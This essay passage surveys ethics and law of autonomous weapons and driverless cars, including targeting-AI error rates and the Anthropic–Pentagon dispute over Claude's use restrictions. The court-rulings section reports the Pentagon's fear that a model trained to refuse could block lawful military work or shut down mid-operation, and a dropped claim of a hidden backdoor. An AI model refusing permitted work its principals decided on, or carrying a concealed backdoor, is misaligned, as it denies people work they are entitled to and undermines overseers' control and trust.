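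Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules for a machine to follow, and that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a soldier who obeys the laws of war but enlisted because he enjoys killing. The argument about rules is partly about reliability, because a learned system doesn't need a complete list if its decisions match those of good human judges. No test result would refute the argument about reasons, but it is less persuasive for a machine than for the soldier, who is alarming partly because of what he might do when nobody is watching.

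The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the most influential argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks who is to blame:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users that the machine might make such choices.
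3. The commander is not responsible if she could not predict or control what the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So using it would be unjust.

Armies reject the third premise. Karen Gibson, a retired general who directed intelligence for US Central Command, said that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer", according to Air Force Times. Sparrow would ask whether that is fair or whether the army just needs someone to blame. Holding the commander responsible can be fair if she knows the risk. Suppose she releases 1,000 drones knowing that about 1% will hit civilians. She can't tell which ones will, but she chose to accept about ten such strikes, much as a commander does when using artillery that sometimes misses. If nobody has measured the error rate, she doesn't know what she is accepting, and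 Sparrow's argument is much stronger.

Simpson and Müller (2016) also reject Sparrow's conclusion. They argue that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly among soldiers and civilians, and that some autonomous weapons could do so. On this view, much of the moral question again depends on evidence.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed. It also has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half thought all civilians deserved dignity and respect.

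Arkin proposed a component called an ethical governor, which checks each attack before the weapon can fire. It blocks the attack if a rule forbids it or the expected civilian harm is too great. In one simulation, based on a real incident in Afghanistan in 2006, the governor stopped a drone from firing at fighters gathered in a cemetery. Arkin has supported a pause on deploying such robots until they can meet the standard of human soldiers, but not a permanent ban.

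The governor depends on the information it receives. It could protect the cemetery because someone had given it the cemetery's location. If a detector classifies a farmer's shovel as a rifle, the governor will apply its rules correctly but treat the farmer as armed. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is even harder, since experienced lawyers can disagree about how much harm is excessive.

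A remote human operator also has no need to shoot first in self-defence, so armies can remove some of the danger that makes soldiers fire too soon and still keep human judgment. Arkin could reply that remote operators still get tired, angry and careless. But robots should be compared with a well-trained person using good sensors, not with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. Soldiers also sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, which a robot that follows only the rules would not do.

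### Why battlefield accuracy is hard to measure

Unlike pedestrians, soldiers try to fool the sensors used to detect them. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers trained a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

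Camouflage can also make a weapon more dangerous to civilians. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are military. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will pick out 45 military vehicles and about 48 civilian ones, so just over half of its targets will be civilian. If the enemy's camouflage halves the number of military vehicles the detector finds, about two-thirds of its targets will be civilian. An army that tested the detector before the camouflage appeared would not know that the civilian share had risen.

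According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 show that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may do better, but an army can't collect as many training pictures of an enemy's missile launchers as a car company can of pedestrians, and the enemy may hide its newest weapons until a war begins.

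After an attack, the two sides may also disagree about what the target was. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base and had once been inside its walls. Former officials blamed outdated information that people had supplied, not an AI error, though the Pentagon had given no official explanation at the time. Even a perfect ethical governor would have allowed the strike if its map still showed the school as a military building.

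By early April the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets, all of which the White House claimed were legitimate military ones. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that journalists found destroyed civilian buildings and that critics blamed reliance on AI. An error rate of 1% would mean 130 mistaken strikes, but nobody can calculate the actual rate without an agreed count of mistakes, and the side that fired has both the best records and a strong reason not to publish its errors.

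Some mistakes become clear afterwards. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew accepted the classification and shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a British inquiry that blamed several factors, including the battery's autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity. Investigators could establish what happened because the two countries were allies.

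### The targeting test that scored 25%

People often repeat a story about an Air Force program that was right only 25% of the time, despite an expected accuracy of 90%. It comes from a December 2021 Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, about remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. The experimental program had performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. When the testers had it find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent".

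The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an accuracy that the Air Force had predicted or measured. Slashdot's headline, *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, kept this distinction, but retellings can omit it. Air Force Times writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", though Simpson described a test with a changed sensor and angle, not a battle.

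The correct version is in some ways more worrying, because a program that assigns such high confidence to its wrong answers would not flag them for a person to review. A commander who let it attack 100 targets at 90% confidence would expect about ten mistakes, but it would make about 75.

Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI targeting. One result from an experimental program, reported without the number of images, is also weak evidence about 2026 systems. AI systems still make errors in newer experiments, some harder to notice. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in a 2025 Air Force exercise, AI drew up battle plans quickly but sometimes chose the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An official there expected the error rate to fall but said a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

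### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might meet the human judgment requirement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

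The directive also requires realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from that review, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles attacking a ship, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

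These rules emphasize reliability but set no maximum error rate. They are also department policy, so a later secretary can change them without asking Congress.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's fear

American defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that have always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how these terms led to a public fight. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

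Based on the company's training and testing of Claude, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic therefore objected to this use because of its models' limits at the time, and did not claim that no machine should ever decide to kill. Its objection to surveillance also concerned rights, because it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

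The restrictions did not keep Claude out of war. Air Force Times reports that Maven uses Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of strikes against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If only a few people checked the targets, they had little time to question each recommendation, and people in a hurry tend to accept what a machine suggests. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic's distinction between recommending a target and choosing one matters less at that speed.

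The Pentagon argued mainly that elected leaders and their officers should decide how a country fights, because they answer for it and a software supplier does not. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never claim a veto. His under secretary, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said that its leaders had once told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction, an arrangement that no commander under attack could rely on.

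The America First Policy Institute makes a similar case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It argues that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Amodei replied that he accepted the military's authority over operations and wanted limits only on "high-level usage areas" (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

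Both sides worried about unreliable models, Anthropic that Claude would attack when it shouldn't and the Pentagon that it would refuse when it was needed. Testing can measure both kinds of error, and the Pentagon already tested each new version before use. If Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful uses", Directive 3000.09 would still have required tests and usually a review before Claude could control a weapon. But the Pentagon alone would have judged whether the results were good enough, and Anthropic, which trained the model, had already said they were not.

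### Two rulings under two laws

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

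Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It reasoned that preventing a company's financial losses mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military obtained AI during a war (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

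The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether a bad motive is needed | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
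| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government had backed away from its claim of a hidden "backdoor". She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

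Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But they held that training restrictions into Claude, which Anthropic admitted doing, could count as manipulating the product. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company would do so again to block work the military needed. That fear is compatible with Lin's evidence, because a company that can't change an installed model can still train the next one to refuse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and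 cause an operation to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage." National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that other companies might worry about the majority's reading because it could apply to a supplier that sends out ordinary software updates or can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

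The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

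Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose human targets. The laws at issue concern sabotage, procurement and free speech, so a final ruling for either side would not settle that question.

### UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference, which agreed only to "consider proposals" over ten days the following year.

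The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended on the morning of 21 November after talks through the night, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Russia's procedural objections had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

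WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. The agreement sets a clearer goal than the 2021 decision did, but the countries that blocked a treaty can still do so in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster bombs. That would avoid the veto, but the main makers of these weapons might never join.

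The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules that respond to both kinds of objection. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and any that target people, however predictable. Better engineering could make a weapon comply with the first rule but not the second. Other autonomous weapons, such as those that shoot down missiles, would remain legal with limits on where and how long they operate.

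### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear powers have made stronger public commitments to human control over nuclear weapons than over other weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the 2022 commitments nor the 2024 agreement. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible if its leaders were killed, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to launch the missiles.

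These pledges look like objections in principle, because none of them expires when AI reaches a certain accuracy. Concerns about reliability also strongly support them. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. If a warning system gave one false alarm every ten years and a real attack came once in 1,000 years, only about one alarm in 100 would be real, so a machine that launched at every alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake. No army can run the thousands of real trials needed to show that a machine would distinguish real attacks from false alarms.

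A country can promise to keep a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons and still use AI to analyze the warning data. If the AI reports an attack with high confidence, a president may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

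## Who gives permission and who answers for deaths

Before anyone can measure how often driverless cars kill people, regulators have to decide whether the cars may carry passengers. With so little evidence, much depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a car is dangerous before stopping it, most new cars will reach the road. Requiring the company to show first that its car is safe will delay some cars by years and keep others off the road permanently.

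### Three ways of giving permission

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards NHTSA writes, and they can sell the cars without waiting for an official to examine them. NHTSA can test a car later and order a recall if it breaks a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. It is therefore mainly up to NHTSA to prove a violation or defect, after the car is in use.

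In the European Union and other places that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a type of vehicle. It submits documents and sample vehicles, and the authority checks them against the rules, usually with help from a testing organization. This is called type approval, and one approval can be valid in many countries.

In California, a company applies for a revocable permit to run driverless cars in a particular area under particular conditions, and then reports regularly to the state. After a serious failure, the state can suspend or narrow the permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The company then has to show that it has fixed the problem.

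| | Self-certification | Approval before sale | Licence that can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | US federal rules | EU and UN rules | California |
| Before use | Company declares that it complies | Company convinces an approval authority | Company convinces a licensing body |
| After a failure | Regulator must show a defect or a broken standard | Authority can demand a repair or withdraw approval | Regulator can suspend the permit first |
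| Companies' main complaint | Standards assume a human driver | Approval is slow | Rules differ from place to place |
| Critics' main complaint | The public is exposed before anyone checks | A car can pass the tests and fail on the road | Regulators depend on what companies tell them |

### Zoox and the missing steering wheel

Amazon's company Zoox needed an exemption from the federal standards because its robotaxi lacks equipment that only a human driver would use. The robotaxi is a pod with two facing benches and no steering wheel or pedals. Many of Waymo's robotaxis are ordinary Jaguars with sensors and software added. They didn't need an exemption because they still have a driver's controls and so meet the standards. None of the standards measures how well the software drives.

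Zoox at first denied that it needed permission. It self-certified its pod in 2022, and NHTSA investigated that certification until 2025, when the agency allowed demonstration rides. In July 2026 NHTSA let Zoox charge fares, the first such exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi, as Levin reports in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. The company may deploy up to 2,500 pods a year for two years. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) lists wipers, mirrors, sun visors and manual brake controls among the requirements that NHTSA waived. In return, Zoox has to send the agency detailed data on crashes and other safety incidents.

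An exemption reverses the usual burden of proof. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's Zoox wins limited federal approval for its autonomous vehicle*, NHTSA said Zoox had demonstrated that its pods were at least as safe as conventional vehicles. Zoox can't have demonstrated this with data on deaths. If 2,500 pods had each driven 150 miles a day from the first day, they would have needed two years to cover the 275 million miles without a death that the usual test requires, and the exemption will have run out by then.

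Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put it into service in Austin, and NHTSA began investigating whether the company had certified it properly. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, called the investigation a sign that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla", in remarks quoted by Techdirt. Under self-certification, a company that disagrees with the regulator about the rules can start operating before the dispute is resolved.

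This model also relies on recalls. A software recall needs no visit to a garage, but it usually follows an incident. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in May 2026 because they might drive onto flooded roads, and Zoox recalled its software because of how it responded to smoke. In July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews, according to Claims Journal. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. An examiner could have tested how the cars handled floods, smoke and fire engines before they carried anyone, but no federal standard required such tests.

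### State permits and local politics

The federal exemption lets Zoox build and deploy the pod, but states can still decide whether it may operate. Zoox could start charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026. In California it needed two more permits, one from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and one from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

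Cities have little say over the robotaxis on their streets. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted to ask the state for authority over when and how robotaxis operate there. One council member complained that the city hadn't known when they were coming. Companies answer that a car can't follow different rules in each city it crosses on a single trip.

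Local control also lets officials refuse for reasons other than safety. In November 2026, a bill to allow robotaxis in Washington, D.C., failed in a council committee on a 3–3 vote. The bill included a limit of 800 vehicles and a right for rideshare drivers to organize (Fox 5 DC, *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, 2026). Ibrahim (2026) writes in the opinion piece *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* that the main objection was still the loss of driving jobs, and calls it absurd to ban cars that may save lives because they compete with unionized workers.

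Few lives were at stake under that bill. If 800 cars each replaced 150 miles of human driving a day, they would cover about 44 million miles a year. Human drivers covering that many miles a year would kill about one person every two years at the national rate. Using the injury rates from the IIHS study, the cars might prevent about 50 injury crashes a year. Refusing them would do real harm, but council members could reasonably weigh that against people's jobs. The harm would grow if the city kept refusing while robotaxis spread elsewhere.

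### Bills in Congress

Companies want one national law. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, sponsored by the Ohio Republican Bob Latta, would require the maker of an automated vehicle to write a safety case. FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026) explains that the safety case would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, and how the car deals with pedestrians and cyclists. Manufacturers would also report serious crashes and, every quarter, the miles their cars drove with the automation on. These reports would supply the data IIHS lacked when it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

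In exchange, states would lose much of their power to keep the cars out. The bill, quoted in Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, would forbid a state to prohibit the sale of an automated vehicle "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, wrote in a blog post quoted by FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) that the bill would cut the current patchwork of state rules "to tatters". Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that Tesla and Honda praised the plan for a single national framework.

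Consumer Reports objects that manufacturers could certify their own safety claims without independent verification. Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, told the House subcommittee that his group had "grave concerns" about what it considered an unnecessary assertion of federal authority (Brooks (2026)). Consumer Reports' objection is stronger, because a safety case needs an independent reviewer who can reject it. The bill would weaken the states, which have that power, without providing a federal reviewer to replace them.

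The subcommittee advanced the bill 12–11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, though she expected Congress to agree on a law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The full committee later approved a broader car-safety bill 48–1, but that bill had no major provisions on automated driving.

A separate bill on driverless trucks won wider support. In May the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for a highway package that would give the government two years to write a standard for them. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer would have to show in a safety case that its truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. Any automated vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would still need a person on board. Despite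 the Mondaq headline, the full House never voted on the package. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Congress would probably extend the existing highway law and leave the matter to the new Congress that meets in January 2027. So at the start of December 2026 the United States still had no federal law written for driverless vehicles.

NHTSA has meanwhile been changing its own standards. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In October it proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn-signal controls and standardizing an optional blue-green lamp to show that a car is driving itself. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes the agency as saying that such equipment costs money and doesn't provide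 the same safety benefit in a car nobody can drive by hand. That reasoning is sensible, but the proposals remove old requirements without testing the software that replaces the driver. A rule about the software is at a much earlier stage, and NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should assess a car's driving.

### The same pod in Europe

Suppose Zoox wanted to run its pods in Hamburg. Under European rules from 2022, an approval authority would audit how the company manages safety, examine its evidence that the pod can handle the hazards on its routes, and test the pod on a track and on real roads. Under German law, Zoox would also need a local authority's approval for the area and a qualified person who supervises the pods remotely and can switch them off.

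The European rules suggest a guide figure of one death in ten million hours of driving. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in 250 million miles, or about 2.7 times better than American drivers. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet this figure, a company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. The 2022 rules limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. Driving day and night, 1,500 pods would take more than two years to accumulate that many hours. If authorities insisted on direct proof, they could never approve the first pod, so they have to rely mostly on audits, simulation and staged tests.

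Type approval is also difficult to apply to software that changes every few weeks. The National Academies note that most safety-critical fields require makers to test and certify a system again after changing it. A company can avoid some of that work by agreeing in advance on which changes are minor, but a small change to a neural network can have large effects. Approval also doesn't stop a manufacturer from cheating, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

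The UN's vehicle forum has been working on a single set of requirements for all automated driving. Its existing rules let carmakers win approval for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In January 2026 a working group agreed on a much broader draft and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. If adopted, it would take effect around January 2027. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, a safety case, successful tests and continued reporting once their cars were on the road. A parallel text covers countries that don't use type approval, such as the United States, so the two groups of countries could require similar evidence but differ on who must check it.

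### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires government authorization, in addition to type approval, before a car may drive itself. The government must be satisfied that the car can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must put itself forward as the authorized self-driving entity and answer for how the car drives. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

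A person in the driving seat of an authorized car is a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, even if it runs a red light. She still has to insure the car and take over when it gives her enough warning. If she ignores the warning, she loses her protection from prosecution. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving if the government hasn't authorized it.

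The government can fine the company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorization. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, as air-accident investigators do. Most of this system is not yet in use, because the government plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. It planned a separate permit scheme to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Taxi-like services would also need the consent of the local licensing authority.

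China has combined city permits with national pilots. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations let driverless cars operate in approved areas. When one is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager must pay, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The national government began a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in 2023. In December 2025 it approved the first two Level 3 models, one for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for some roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. It has since drafted a mandatory national safety standard. Starting with two models on a few roads limits the harm if a system fails, but outsiders can learn little from these pilots unless the companies publish crash and mileage data.

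### The postponed duties in the EU AI Act

In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act, which mostly don't cover cars. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of particular uses, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own European safety laws.

Companies had argued that they couldn't comply because the technical standards explaining how to do so weren't ready. Digital-rights groups saw the delay as a concession to industry that left people unprotected while the systems spread. Both have a point. A vague duty is hard to meet, and during the delay a hospital can install triage software without the testing records and human oversight that Article 14 and the rest of the Act will require.

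For most of the uses the Act lists, "approval before sale" means that the developer assesses its own system and declares that it complies, much as an American carmaker does. AI inside regulated products generally goes through the product's own approval procedure, which may involve an independent body.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Permission settles who may use a machine, but somebody may still die, and the family will want to know who is responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with machines that learn there may be no answer:

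1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about its behaviour and can control it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so its makers can't fully predict or control what it will do.
3. Its operator can't either.
4. So when the machine causes harm that neither could have foreseen, nobody is responsible in the usual sense.

Matthias thought that society must either stop using machines that learn as they operate or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. His argument fits today's robotaxis only partly. A Waymo doesn't learn while it drives, because the company trains the software, tests it and decides when to release it. Its engineers still can't predict every mistake, but they know there will be some. A company that puts thousands of cars on the road knowing this has made a choice it can answer for, as has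 a commander who releases weapons with a known error rate.

Lawyers also reply that the first premise has never been true of compensation. An employer pays for harm that an employee does at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, and in many countries the keeper of a dangerous animal pays when it bites. The law can likewise require the maker, operator or insurer of a machine to pay for its mistakes without finding anyone personally at fault. This compensates victims and gives the people best placed to prevent the harm a reason to do so.

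Compensation and a repair don't satisfy people who want someone to deserve blame. John Danaher (2016) describes a "retribution gap": people who have been badly hurt look for a wrongdoer to punish, and a machine isn't a suitable one. He worries that they will then punish somebody who doesn't deserve it. If a company hid a fault or ignored warnings, it is a wrongdoer. But some deaths will come from a mistake that careful people made every reasonable effort to prevent, and in those cases compensation and a repair may be all anyone can fairly demand.

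### Two crashes with Autopilot

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Data from the car showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Los Angeles prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. According to TRT World, this was probably the first American felony prosecution of a driver over a death involving a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest and in 2023 received two years' probation.

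There was no responsibility gap in this case, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system and Riad was legally the driver throughout. It is harder to say whether he alone should have been held responsible, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Tesla had designed a system that relied on them to do it.

A federal jury in Miami considered that question in August 2025. One evening in 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

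McGee admitted that he hadn't been watching, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash and that McGee alone had caused it. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to expect too much from it. They also accused the company of holding back data from the car. An expert they hired eventually recovered the data.

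The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict. Most of what Tesla owes is therefore punishment, which shows that a jury can fault a company's design decisions even when it can't identify one guilty engineer. Dividing the blame also gives both parties a reason to be careful. But the family waited six years for a verdict and needed experts to reconstruct what the car had done, which few victims can afford.

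Unlike McGee, a passenger in a Level 4 taxi such as a Zoox pod has no accelerator to press and no duty to watch the road, so responsibility falls on the companies that built and run the taxi. Full automation can make responsibility clearer than partial automation does, if the law specifies in advance which company is responsible.

### Compensation without a culprit

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect. The insurer, which has the lawyers and engineers to pursue a claim, can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, perhaps the manufacturer. The self-driving entity created by the 2024 Act answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour, so it faces sanctions for a fault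 even when the insurer has paid the victim.

The European Union takes a different approach in its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and AI and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply a necessary one, while the software remains under its control. These rules close much of Matthias's gap for financial compensation, because a maker can't escape liability by arguing that the machine learned the mistake on its own.

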